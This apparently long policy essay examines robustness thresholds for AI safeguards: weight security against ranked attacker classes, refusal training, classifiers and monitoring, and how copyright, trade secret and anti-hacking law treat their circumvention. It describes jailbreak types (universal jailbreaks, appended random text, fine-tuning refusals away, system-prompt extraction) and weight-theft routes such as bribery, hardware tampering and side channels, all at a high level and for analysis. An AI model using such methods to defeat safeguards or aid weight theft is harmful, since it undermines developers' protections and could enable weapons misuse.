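# When AI safeguards are strong enough to rely on: robustness thresholds for model weights and refusals

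## Weights, refusals and the idea of a threshold

Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, can write software, answer graduate-level science questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Some of the same abilities could help someone build a biological weapon or mount a cyberattack. The companies that develop these models therefore try to keep outsiders from copying them and to make the public version refuse dangerous requests. Neither protection works every time. A robustness threshold is the level of resistance to attack above which a protection counts as adequate for a given purpose.

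A thief would copy a model's weights, which are numbers. A modern AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, explains that during training an algorithm adjusts the strength of those connections when the model makes mistakes, and that each strength is a "weight". The finished weights amount to one very large file. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the research organisation RAND, put the size for frontier models in the terabytes. Know-how about building models is spread across code, documents and people's memories, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that some of it can leak in a brief conversation. The weights contain far too many numbers for anyone to pass on that way.

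### Between a request and an answer

When a user types a question into a chat window, the developer can step in at several points before and after the answer appears. Most developers now use more than one safeguard (any technical measure against misuse), so that one may catch what another misses.

Access limits apply first and determine who may send requests, and to which version of the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that, as the company prepared to release GPT-6 Astra, it planned to give a small group of testers access to the model's advanced cybersecurity functions before anyone else. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which covers the measures around Claude Opus 4, describes a related arrangement in which the company vets an organisation and then exempts it from certain blocks.

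The next safeguard is a set of safety classifiers, separate AI systems that check the request, and later the answer, and block what they classify as dangerous. Anthropic's classifiers are themselves language models. To train them, the company sorted uses of its models into prohibited ones, clearly permissible ones, and a middle group that might be legitimate but relates to weapons. It then generated artificial examples of each. OpenAI also runs classifiers on the model's activations, the intermediate values the network computes while producing an answer.

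In refusal training, the developer further adjusts the model's weights until the model tends to decline certain requests. The refusal comes from the same network that could have written the dangerous answer, rather than from a separate filter. OpenAI also trained an adjustable boundary into Astra, so that the model declines a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

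Monitoring, in the narrow sense, happens after the model has answered. (The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) uses the word more broadly, for anything that tracks hardware, prompts, internal computations or outputs.) A system that reviews past conversations can take longer and use more computing power than a live classifier, so it performs better, but it runs too late to stop the answer in question. Anthropic uses such systems to find jailbreaks, which are prompting techniques that get a model to do what its safeguards were meant to prevent. It then aims to strengthen its classifiers against them within days to weeks.

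### Why refusals depend on weight security

Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the access limits, classifiers and monitoring, which all run on the developer's own servers. Refusal training is stored in the weights, so the thief gets it too, but can undo it by training the model further. The same is true of anyone who downloads weights that a developer has published. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) notes that small teams with access to the weights can remove some safeguards cheaply. It also points out that weights can get out without a break-in, as when Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after the company began giving it to researchers on request.

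The thief's running costs are low, too. RAND cited a reported $78 million for training GPT-4, a leading 2023 model, and an estimate of under half a cent for using it to process a thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Those figures are from 2024, but the gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of running a copy is the reason to steal one. Besides the weights and computing power, the thief needs only the model's architecture, which specifies how the weights fit together, and RAND thought an attacker might be able to infer it from the weights.

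Even perfect security for the weights does not prevent jailbreaks, because a person using a jailbreak never touches the weights and only sends text through the same public interface as everyone else. The bypass that led the US government to put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 used only prompts, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Guidance tends to cover either theft of the weights or misuse through the interface. RAND's study excludes misuse through legitimate interfaces, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* excludes theft of the model.

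For a given attacker, then, the cost of getting forbidden help from a model is roughly

min(cost of stealing the weights + cost of removing the refusals, cost of a jailbreak).

Making one of the two routes much harder than the other does little to stop that attacker. If a company spends heavily on classifiers but a criminal group could still steal the weights, the group will probably steal the weights. The formula leaves out time, though, and theft is the worse failure because its effects last longer. A developer can patch a jailbreak after discovering it but can't recall a stolen copy of the weights, which will keep working for as long as someone has the hardware to run it.

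### The four parts of a threshold

Developers have been writing conditions of this kind into their policies since about 2023. Anthropic based the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks, on "if-then" commitments. If a model passed a certain level of dangerous capability, the company should bring in stricter safeguards against misuse and weight theft. A robustness threshold is a way to judge whether those safeguards are good enough, which the if-then commitments leave open.

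A usable threshold has four parts: what is being protected; the attacker and the money, time, skill and access they have; the result that counts as failure; and the consequence of passing or failing. A claim that omits any of these means little. "This safeguard stops 95% of attacks" could refer to attacks that a teenager made in an afternoon or that an intelligence agency developed over a year. The AI Security Institute similarly advises developers to name the threat actors and assumptions behind each safeguard requirement.

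Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard, which the company activated for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, supplies an example of each kind.

| | Weight theft | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Protected thing | The model's weights | The model's capacity to give people with basic scientific training significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Attacker and budget | Criminal hackers, terrorist groups, corporate spies, employees without access to the systems that process the weights, and untargeted state hacking. Out of scope: states that target the company specifically, and about ten other groups with state-level resources | Misusers with "realistic access levels and resources" |
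| Failure | An attacker obtains the weights | An attacker can consistently extract information that greatly increases their ability to cause catastrophe, compared with other available tools |
| Consequence | Pass: Anthropic may deploy the model, after checking that it doesn't need the next level of protection. Fail: Anthropic may deploy it only if the company's leadership approves interim measures that give the same level of assurance | The same |

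(Anthropic has since rewritten the policy behind this standard. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call version 3.0 its most significant update yet, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026. The 2025 standard is still a convenient specimen because it spells out so much.)

In the weight-theft column, the threshold depends almost entirely on the row about the attacker. Anthropic's previous level, ASL-2, protected model weights against opportunistic theft, and ASL-3 extended that protection to sophisticated non-state attackers. RAND's five security levels for weights are likewise defined by the strongest class of attacker each should stop. The ASL-3 exclusions reflect how much attackers would gain from the model as much as how hard they are to stop. Anthropic excluded the best-resourced states because it expected testing to confirm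 that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. If that expectation were wrong, the safeguards in the jailbreak column would be inadequate too, because a state that had the weights would not need a jailbreak.

The jailbreak column defines failure by capability gain, meaning what a bypass gives an attacker beyond what other available tools already provide. An answer the model should have refused is not enough on its own. Anthropic does not aim to stop a user from extracting a single commonly available fact, such as the chemical formula of a nerve agent, and it is less concerned about jailbreaks that make the model much less intelligent. It is most concerned about a highly effective universal jailbreak, a reusable technique that extracts detailed and accurate information on most questions in a whole domain. Anthropic's reasoning is that building a chemical weapon is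 a long process in which many things can go wrong, so a would-be attacker needs a source that keeps answering questions.

Even so, nobody could use this column to decide whether a safeguard had passed a test. In a footnote, Anthropic declines to fix the number of hours of red-teaming (having skilled people try to defeat the protection), the testers' level of access, or the pass-fail criteria. It explains that a principled pass mark depends on other things, such as how good the monitoring is and how fast the company can respond. That is a fair engineering point, but it also means that Anthropic both designs the test and decides afterwards what counts as passing.

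A robustness threshold can be a number. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a project of the testing organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) count a jailbreak as universal when it succeeds on more than 75% of attempts in at least one of five domains of weapons and cyber misuse. They assume a modest attacker who combines mostly public techniques into fixed prompts and doesn't adapt them to the target's answers. The result affects a model's place in a public ranking but not whether a developer may release it.

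### Effective, perfect, present, reasonable

People who argue about safeguards often use these four words interchangeably, but a threshold set for one will be wrong for another.

Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, and it achieves its current robustness partly by setting its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are likely harmless. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and judged the safeguards as a whole sufficient for release. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker with ten tries would get through at least once about 59% of the time, since 1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 0.59. Real attempts aren't independent, and the 91.5% seems to describe the model's own refusals, not the classifiers and monitoring behind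 them. But the calculation shows why the definition of a threshold should include how many attempts an attacker gets before the company notices, because a success rate per attempt is hard to interpret without that number.

At the other extreme, a plan can require only that a safeguard exist. The AI company Magic wrote in its safety framework that it would train its models "to robustly refuse" requests for harmful help and that it might add output classifiers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores such documents, gave Magic 0% for quantitative thresholds on these measures, but noted that the company could probably add one easily, such as a refusal rate on a set of test questions. A checklist that only required refusal training would pass Magic's plan, along with nearly any model whose refusals are easy to bypass.

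"Reasonable" is the trickiest of the four because it describes the developer's conduct, usually compared with what others in the industry do. Timm and colleagues propose a minimal standard of this type, which calls for known defences that several developers already use. They note that meeting it does not guarantee a secure model. The European Union's code of practice for the most advanced models calls for "an adequate" level of security protection, according to ASIS International, a body for security professionals. That could mean either adequate effort or adequate results, and adequate effort may not produce adequate results. Anthropic thinks that if a developer publishes a model's weights, it may be "difficult or impossible" for the safeguards to pass its red-teaming tests, because fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) is likely to remove them so easily. Such a developer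 might use every known defence and still have an ineffective safeguard.

### Punishing a bypass and relying on a safeguard

Laws can attach very different consequences to a threshold. Copyright law already protects technical locks on films, games and books, called technological protection measures, and circumventing one can be unlawful. A legislature could treat AI safeguards similarly, with the threshold determining how good a safeguard has to be before bypassing it is an offence.

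Or the threshold could apply to the developer. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to mitigate the risks that stem from them. Under a law of that kind, someone has to decide when a developer may rely on a safeguard, such as its classifiers, to claim that the risk is under control or to argue that it should not be liable for what a determined attacker did.

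There is a case for using one level for both purposes. A developer who wants legal protection for a safeguard should perhaps have to make it reasonably strong first, and the prospect of that protection would be an incentive to do so. But a single level creates a problem when a safeguard is weak. In July 2026 Timm and colleagues estimated that an attacker with their toolkit would spend about $58 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. If the level were low enough to include Grok's safeguards, xAI could rely on them even though they are so cheap to break. If it were high enough to rule out that reliance, someone who broke them to get help with a nerve agent would face no penalty for the bypass. Timm and colleagues warn that malicious actors who meet resistance from one model could look for a weaker one, so a high level would remove the penalty for breaking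 the safeguards of the models that attackers are most likely to end up using.

This suggests setting a lower threshold for punishing people who bypass a safeguard than for relying on it. Banning circumvention also does little to justify relying on a safeguard, since the ban is unlikely to deter someone planning mass murder. But if the threshold for punishment were so low that the rule covered every bypass of every safeguard, it would, on its face, apply to Timm and colleagues, who defeated the safeguards of two companies' models hundreds of times and shared the transcripts privately with those companies.

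## What existing law means by an effective protection

Copyright law already separates locks that people may bypass freely from locks that they may not, and in the United States a lock needs to do very little to qualify for protection. Section 1201 of the copyright statute, which Congress added through the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) in 1998, forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. The statute defines that phrase by how the measure works in normal use, not by how hard it is to break.

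### The American test, phrase by phrase

The official text, in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, has five relevant parts. The standard example is a film on DVD, which studios scramble with a cipher called the Content Scramble System (CSS). A licensed DVD player holds the keys that unscramble the film.

| Words of the definition | What has to be true | On a film DVD |
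|---|---|---|
| "in the ordinary course of its operation" | The measure works this way in normal use, whatever happens when someone attacks it | A customer plays the disc on a licensed player |
| "requires" | Nobody gets in without doing what follows | Without unscrambling, there is no picture |
| "the application of information, or a process or a treatment" | The user or the user's device supplies something, such as a password or key, or performs some operation | The player applies its keys |
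| "with the authority of the copyright owner" | The owner has approved that way in | Manufacturers get the keys under licence |
| "to gain access to the work" | Copyright protects the thing behind the lock | The film |

The statute separately defines "circumvent" as unscrambling, decrypting, or otherwise acting to "avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate, or impair" a measure without the copyright owner's authority. An owner who sues has to show both an effective measure and an act of circumvention.

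This is incomplete as a robustness threshold because it specifies what is protected (a copyrighted work) and the consequence (liability for whoever circumvents the protection), but not the attacker, the budget or the success rate.

### Weak ciphers, open doors and signs

The lack of a strength requirement came up in the first big case. In 1999 programmers released DeCSS, a program that unscrambled DVDs, and the hacker magazine *2600* posted it online. When the film studios sued, in *Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes*, the defendants argued that CSS couldn't "effectively" control anything because it used 40-bit keys. There are only about a trillion such keys (2^40 ≈ 1.1 × 10^12), few enough for a computer to try them all. Judge Lewis Kaplan rejected the argument in 2000. He held that a player had to apply the keys to show the film, and that was enough to make CSS effective. He reasoned that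 if breakable locks lost their legal protection, the law would protect only the locks that didn't need it. The federal appeals court in New York upheld his injunction in 2001, and other courts have followed him on weak ciphers.

A much better lock can fail the same test if it is on the wrong door. Lexmark, a printer maker, put a chip in its toner cartridges that exchanged a code with the printer, and the printer would not run if the codes didn't match. Static Control sold chips that imitated Lexmark's, so that other companies' cartridges would work. Lexmark claimed that these chips circumvented an access control on the software inside its printers. In 2004 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the Midwest, disagreed, because anyone who bought a printer could read that software straight out of its memory without going through the exchange. The judges compared the chip to a lock on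 the back door of a house that has no lock on the front. They took care to add that a lock need not be impervious. Their objection was that nobody had to pass this one. (The Supreme Court's 2014 ruling between the same two companies concerned false advertising and left the point alone.)

Some measures state a restriction without enforcing it. Many websites have a robots.txt file that lists the pages automated crawlers should leave alone, but a crawler can ignore it. The publisher Ziff Davis claimed that OpenAI had circumvented an access control by ignoring the file. Judge Sidney Stein, in New York, dismissed that claim in December 2025 and likened the file to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass. A crawler doesn't have to supply a key or perform any process before the page loads.

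YouTube's "rolling cipher" is harder to classify. Anyone can watch most YouTube videos for free, but the address of the underlying video stream carries a signature that YouTube encrypts and keeps changing (McCarthy, *This Week in the “DMCA Eating Copyright Law”*, 2026), and a downloading tool has to decode it. Copyright owners have sued AI companies under section 1201, alleging that they used such tools to collect training data. The defendants answer, much as Static Control did, that the measure doesn't control access to works anyone can already reach. They also argue that the cipher is a copy control, a measure that lets people see a work but stops them from copying it. The DMCA bans the sale of tools that defeat copy controls but not the act of defeating one. Suno, which makes an AI music generator, relied on that distinction, according to the August 2026 court order in ChatGPT Is Eating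 the World's *Judge Saylor Grants 1st Motion to Amend Complaint in UMG v Suno* (2026). The plaintiffs reply that one measure can be both an access control and a copy control, as Chambers' *DMCA Section 1201 Claims* summarises.

So far judges have mostly let these claims go ahead. Judge Saylor allowed the record companies to add theirs against Suno. In *Cordova v. Huneault*, a California court held that it made no difference that the public could watch the videos. Ted Entertainment, which owns several YouTube channels, can now proceed with its cases against Snap, ByteDance and Apple, according to TechCentral.ie's *Lawsuit against Apple over scraping YouTube videos to go ahead*. *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judge in the ByteDance case found it plausible that the company had circumvented at least some of YouTube's protections. *Apple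 Says YouTube's Bad Protections Doom AI Scraping Suit* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that Apple had argued that YouTube's controls fell outside the DMCA because they were "ineffective", the same argument that Kaplan rejected in 2000.

None of these rulings decides that the cipher controls access, because they came at a stage when the judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true. An appeals court may settle the matter in the case of Yout, a downloading site that lost in a Connecticut court in 2022. The appeal was still undecided in November 2025, according to *Yout and RIAA Clash in Court Over YouTube's Alleged Copyright Barriers* (Van der Sar, 2025). Some claims fail early, as Google's own section 1201 suit did against SerpApi, a company that scrapes Google's search results. A judge dismissed that suit in July 2026 but left Google free to refile, according to *Judge Rejects Google's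 Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped* (Masnick, 2026).

McCarthy thinks the YouTube rulings are going wrong. He points out that almost everything on the modern web reaches the user through signed addresses, rotating tokens and rate limits, so if courts treat these as access controls, a great deal of ordinary data collection becomes circumvention. A test without a strength requirement spares judges from assessing how strong a cipher is, but it can also turn a company's routine engineering choices into legal barriers.

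### Europe's "state of the art"

In EU law, Article 6(3) of *Directive 2001/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) defines a technological measure as any technology that, in normal operation, is designed to prevent or restrict acts that the copyright holder has not authorised. The measure is "effective" where the holder controls use of the work through an access control, a protection process such as encryption, or a copy control, "which achieves the protection objective". That last phrase, which American law lacks, seems to make effectiveness depend on results.

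A Finnish court once read it that way. After Finland put the directive into national law in 2005, a group of computer hobbyists and activists set up a website with information on getting round CSS, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Case Could Signal Weakening of Digital Rights Management in Europe* (2007). In 2007 the Helsinki District Court held that CSS was no longer effective because free programs that defeated it had been easy to find for years. Mikko Välimäki, a lawyer for one of the defendants, thought the decision could jeopardize other protections if it survived an appeal, but the Helsinki Court of Appeal reversed it in 2008.

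The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, has since settled on a position between those two rulings. It set out the main principles in a 2014 case about Nintendo's game consoles and applied them in July 2026 in *Anne Frank Fonds v Anne Frank Stichting*. Part of Anne Frank's writings will stay in copyright in the Netherlands until 2037 but is already in the public domain in Belgium and elsewhere. A scholarly edition went online for free, on a site registered to a Belgian association, with a geo-block that turned away visitors in the Netherlands. Readers there could still get in through a virtual private network (VPN), which hides the user's location.

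The court held that a measure can be effective without being unbeatable. A national judge should consider whether it suits its purpose, whether another measure would give comparable protection while interfering less with lawful users, and what the alternatives would cost. The judge should also consider technological development and ways around the measure. A "state of the art" geo-block would seem to pass, even though a VPN defeats it. The website also asked visitors from permitted countries to click a box confirming where they were, but this did not count as effective because it depended entirely on their honesty. An AI model that drops its refusal as soon as the user claims to be a doctor has much the same flaw.

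Because the European test refers to the state of the art, a protection can pass one year and fail a few years later, when attackers have better tools and developers have better defences. The American test does not depend on the state of the art, so CSS still passes because it "requires" a key, as it did in 2000.

The *Anne Frank* case also used the word "effective" for an unusual purpose. It concerned whether the publishers had infringed copyright in the Netherlands, not whether a reader could be punished for using a VPN. The publishers have not infringed if their geo-block is state of the art; otherwise they are responsible, and the VPN company is not. This is a rule about when someone may rely on a safeguard. It is lenient, since a publisher may rely on a measure that a visitor can defeat with a common service. But the possible harm was small, since a failure would only let some Dutch readers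 see a text that Belgians could read legally, and the court gave weight to everyone else's freedom of information. A court that weighed the interests in the same way would probably expect much more of a safeguard whose failure could help someone build a biological weapon.

### Whether encrypted weights are a "work"

Encrypted weights easily satisfy most of the American definition. If a developer encrypts its weights and releases the key only to approved servers, anyone who wants to use the file has to apply information (the key) with the owner's authority. This holds even if the cipher is as weak as CSS, so section 1201 could cover a weights file whose protection would stop hardly any of the attackers on RAND's scale.

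The last part of the definition is difficult to meet because the measure must control access to a work that copyright protects. US copyright covers original expression by a human author and excludes procedures, processes and methods of operation. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that weights are largely not copyrightable because they are in effect the procedure by which a model turns inputs into outputs. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) notes that nobody has conclusively determined whether copyright covers generative AI models.

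One argument for copyright in model weights is that copyright protects computer programs, which are also functional, and developers make many choices about a model's design and training data. But those choices affect the weights only indirectly. An algorithm, not an engineer, sets the individual numbers, so weights look less like a program that someone wrote than like the result of running one. The EU's special database right is a possible alternative, because Article 6(3) also covers it and it rewards investment rather than creativity. But that right applies to collections of independent items that people can look up one at a time, and a single weight means nothing on its own.

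If weights are not a work, someone who breaks the encryption on a file that contains only weights has not violated section 1201, however good the encryption was. A developer might try to get round this by encrypting its source code, which copyright probably does protect, together with the weights. Courts disagree about how far section 1201 reaches in such cases. McCarthy points to two older appeals rulings, *Chamberlain v. Skylink* and *Storage Technology v. Custom Hardware*, in which the judges worried about companies that use minimal technical measures to protect interests unrelated to copyright and then sue under the DMCA.

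There is also a gap in what counts as circumvention, which may matter more in practice. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, most federal district courts that have faced the question have held that logging in with a valid password isn't circumvention, even if the person had no right to use it. In *I.M.S. v. Berkshire*, for example, the judge reasoned that the defendant had not bypassed the measure because it had entered a password that the plaintiff had issued. By that logic, a spy who cracks the encryption on a weights file circumvents a measure but one who tricks an engineer out of her password does not, although a developer worried about theft has to stop both.

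### Refusals and the Copyright Office

Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions from section 1201, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. In the round that ended in October 2024, a petitioner named Weiss asked for an exemption for research into bias in generative AI models. A group of academics and the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection for security researchers, wanted it to cover "trustworthiness" research in general, including attempts to make models produce harmful answers. They worried that researchers who bypassed account bans, usage limits or refusals might be breaking the law.

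The Register, Shira Perlmutter, recommended refusing the exemption, mainly because she thought section 1201 probably didn't prohibit what the researchers were doing. The Librarian refused it.

A login that checks a password or key is a standard access control, but researchers who open a new account after a ban are using valid credentials. A rate limit, which cuts off users who send too many requests too quickly, doesn't control access in the statutory sense, because it requires users to slow down, not to supply anything.

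Refusals and safety classifiers failed to qualify under section 1201 for a similar reason. The Register sorted them into filters on requests and answers, hidden instructions that the developer adds to the user's prompt, and training that makes harmful answers less likely. None of these requires the user to supply information or carry out a process to reach the system, and she noted that a nearly infinite variety of prompts will get through. Section 1201 protects controls that shut out everyone who hasn't met a requirement for access, whereas these safeguards let everyone in and restrict only certain requests and answers.

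The list is also imprecise. The Register cited a 200-request test in which Nvidia's moderation tool blocked 97–99% of the harmful requests but also 2–5% of the helpful ones. In another study, OpenAI's filters missed 60% of phishing-related content even though no one was attacking them.

Even if refusals were access controls, the Register doubted that a jailbreak prompt would circumvent them. As far as she could tell, an AI system processes a jailbreak the same way as any other prompt. The user writes text for the model to answer and doesn't decrypt or disable anything. Of the techniques in the record, she thought adding seemingly random text to the end of a request came closest to traditional circumvention, but she wasn't sure that even this impaired the model's training more than clever wording does.

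She also doubted that removing refusals by fine-tuning would count, partly because researchers had accidentally weakened a model's refusals while fine-tuning it for something harmless. A control that a user can damage unintentionally is unlikely to be effective. This is a rare case of a protection's fragility counting against it under section 1201, and it is hard to reconcile with Kaplan's ruling on CSS. Still, the Register had already found that refusals don't meet the definition for another reason, so her conclusion doesn't depend on this point.

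Another obstacle would remain even if refusals were much stronger. A user who gets a jailbroken model to explain how to make a nerve agent hasn't gained access to anything the developer owns under copyright. Two organisations that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs made a similar argument, saying that getting past a guardrail gives a person no more or less access to the underlying copyrighted work. The Register agreed that the evidence on this was thin, since users of an online service may never interact directly with the model itself. To bring refusals under section 1201, Congress would have to change what the law protects as well as what it means by "effective".

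The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that the Register has to consult, disagreed with her about jailbreaks. It thought that jailbreaking a model into revealing its system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions, would be circumvention if the developer had trained the model to keep them secret. This is the best example for that side of the argument, because the refusal at least protects a text that somebody wrote. NTIA supported an exemption. The Register replied that the jailbreaks described to her were still unlikely to count as circumvention, and that the researchers had not named any project that anyone had dropped because of section 1201.

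The Register's recommendation doesn't bind a court, and she limited it to the evidence she had. Harley Geiger, who testified for the Hacking Policy Council, welcomed the result in a co-written analysis for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy but warned that it isn't an exemption. A researcher who breaks encryption to study something other than security, such as discrimination, probably still violates section 1201. The Register was concerned that an exemption would imply that everything outside it was illegal. She invited researchers to return if they could show that section 1201 itself was hindering their research. Exemptions last three years, so the next round should finish in October 2027.

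This part of the law gives developers little help, and Henderson and Lemley doubt that developers' contracts do much better. Every major developer forbids certain uses in its terms of use, but when Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2025, none had sued a user for money or an injunction over a breach. The only penalty had been an occasional account suspension. Henderson and Lemley accept that weak contracts leave developers with fewer tools against misuse, but they would still prefer legislatures to decide which uses of AI are harmful, partly because private terms also discourage honest research.

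### Trade secrets and reasonable measures

Model weights don't have to be creative to be a trade secret. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information qualifies if it is valuable because competitors don't know it and can't readily work it out by proper means, and if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. An EU directive from the same year similarly requires reasonable steps. A judge therefore considers the quality of the protection as evidence of how careful the owner was.

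Reasonable measures can fall well short of secure ones. In 1970 a federal appeals court held that DuPont did not have to put a roof over a half-built chemical plant to keep its rights, even though two photographers had flown over the site and taken pictures that could reveal a secret process. In a 1991 case about drawings of printing-press parts, Judge Richard Posner reasoned that an owner should take a precaution if it is worth more than it costs, including the productivity lost when employees can't get at the documents they need.

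Under Posner's approach, the more valuable the secret, the more its owner should spend on guarding it. A developer that kept frontier weights on a shared drive behind one password that everyone used might well lose a trade secret case, although the same password would be enough for section 1201. Encryption, short access lists, confidentiality agreements and logs of who opened the file would probably satisfy a judge, but they might not stop a foreign intelligence service. Trade secret law gives owners a remedy after a theft, so a developer can win its case even though its protections failed. A court's finding that the measures were reasonable is therefore poor evidence that the weights were safe. Trade secret law also doesn't protect weights that a developer has published, since they are no longer secret.

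The first difficulty in applying trade secret law to refusals is identifying a secret. A model's knowledge of dangerous chemistry mostly comes from other people's publications, so a jailbreak that extracts it takes nothing confidential from the developer. A system prompt is more likely to qualify. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, which runs an AI service for doctors, sued a rival, Pathway Medical, in federal court in Massachusetts. It alleged that someone at Pathway used a medical professional's identification number to access the service, then prompted the model to disclose its system prompt. OpenEvidence brought claims under trade secret law, section 1201 and the federal anti-hacking statute, which suggests that lawyers are unsure which law covers prompt-based extraction.

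The statute counts theft, bribery, misrepresentation and espionage among the improper ways to obtain a secret, but it permits reverse engineering. Lying about one's identity to get an account looks improper, but asking a chatbot unusual questions through an honestly obtained account is harder to classify. The defendant could also argue that a company has not taken reasonable measures if a few sentences can extract its secret. The robustness of a refusal would then matter in court, and a developer might have to produce red-teaming results to show that it had made a serious effort.

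The volume of queries can matter too. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a program had collected millions of insurance quotes from a public website. Anyone could look up a quote for free, but a federal appeals court held that taking so many by machine might still be improper. A developer could make the same argument against a competitor that copies a model's behaviour by sending it huge numbers of prompts.

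### Computer access after *Van Buren*

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking statute, applies to anyone who accesses a computer "without authorization" or "exceeds authorized access". Some courts used to hold that people exceeded their access by using it for a forbidden purpose. The Supreme Court rejected this reading by six votes to three in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant in Georgia had taken money to look up a licence plate in a law-enforcement database. This broke his department's rules, but he had not exceeded his access because he was entitled to use the database. The majority's test was whether a person may enter a given part of a computer, which it compared to whether a gate is up or down.

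Even a weak access control is enough for the CFAA. An outsider who guesses a bad password or logs in with a stolen one has still entered without permission, though section 1201 may not cover the stolen password. The CFAA is much less useful against insiders. If an engineer's job includes working with the weights file and she copies it to sell to a competitor, she has used access she already had, as the sergeant did. Prosecutors would have to rely on trade secret law instead. A developer that wants the CFAA to apply to its own staff has to give as few of them as possible the right to open the file before any theft occurs.

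How the law treats a refusal depends on whether the refusal is a gate. Someone with an ordinary account is allowed to send prompts, and the majority in *Van Buren* wrote about files, folders and databases that are off limits. A model generates a dangerous answer on request, from the same weights that produce its harmless answers, rather than retrieving it from a restricted folder. On that view, a jailbreak is closer to misuse of permitted access, which *Van Buren* took out of the statute, than to a break-in. A developer would have a better case with a system prompt, which is more like a file. When The New York Times sued OpenAI over its articles, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's prompting of its models amounted to hacking. The U.S. Copyright Office looked at the filing and found no clear link to section 1201.

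The Supreme Court left open whether a gate must be code or can also be a contract or policy. If terms of use can be a gate, violating a clause that forbids jailbreaking might be a federal offence, however weak the model's refusals are. Users who return after a ban are at greater risk. In 2016 a federal appeals court in California held that a company had violated the CFAA by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it in writing to stop. So a researcher who opens a new account after a suspension may face no liability under section 1201, as the Register concluded, but still be liable under the CFAA.

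## How secure model weights must be, and against whom

None of these laws specifies how hard a model's weights should be to steal. To specify this, companies and researchers often use the five security levels that RAND published in 2024, which are based on a ranking of attackers by their resources.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. Some are routine, such as exploiting outdated software or tricking an employee out of a password. Others include bribing staff, tampering with equipment before it reaches the data centre, picking up the faint signals that hardware gives off and, at the extreme, seizing the building by military force. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods, though not necessarily against an AI company.

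| Class | Typical attackers | People and time | Budget for one operation | Level meant to stop them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists | One person with limited expertise, for several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Individual professional hackers | One capable person, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Major criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies; also insiders | Ten experienced professionals, for several months; or an insider with fewer resources but valuable access | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
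| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies | 100 people with varied skills, for a year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, for years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

The budgets exclude what the attacker already has. A state may have spent decades building its tools, so an attack that would cost a newcomer $500,000 can cost the state very little. Even the full $10 million for an OC4 operation is small compared with the nearly $200 million Google reportedly spent training Gemini Ultra.

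To turn the list into levels, the experts scored how feasible each attack method was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5, assuming the target was an average technology company with only basic security. RAND then generally put each defence at the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly use the method it blocks. Eight of the methods are probably infeasible for the three lower classes but feasible for states, so a company that plans only for criminals has little reason to defend against them.

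These scores are rough averages of opinion, and the experts agreed much more about amateurs and criminals than about states. Each score also applies to a single operation, and as with jailbreaks, an attacker who can keep trying is more likely to succeed. According to RAND, the top states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year across all their targets.

### What each level adds

RAND describes each level by the attackers the system should stop and by a benchmark, which lists the measures that should be the minimum needed to stop them. Each benchmark includes everything in the levels below it.

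SL2 mostly requires applying ordinary good security practice everywhere. The company keeps the weights only on servers, encrypts them in transit, and logs every sensitive action. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, even though they are one of the biggest risks at that level.

At SL3, the company assumes that an attacker may already have some access, perhaps as an employee. It allows fewer people to reach the weights, and those people have to use a software interface that makes copying difficult. Sensitive actions can require more than one person's approval. An attacker also has to get through two independent layers of security.

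SL4 has four layers, and the company doesn't rely on software alone for the most critical jobs, because states hold large stocks of zero-days (vulnerabilities the software's maker doesn't know about yet). Hardware limits how fast data can leave, and confidential computing, where available, protects the weights inside the chip while the model is running. The company also vets its investors and occasionally tests its employees' integrity.

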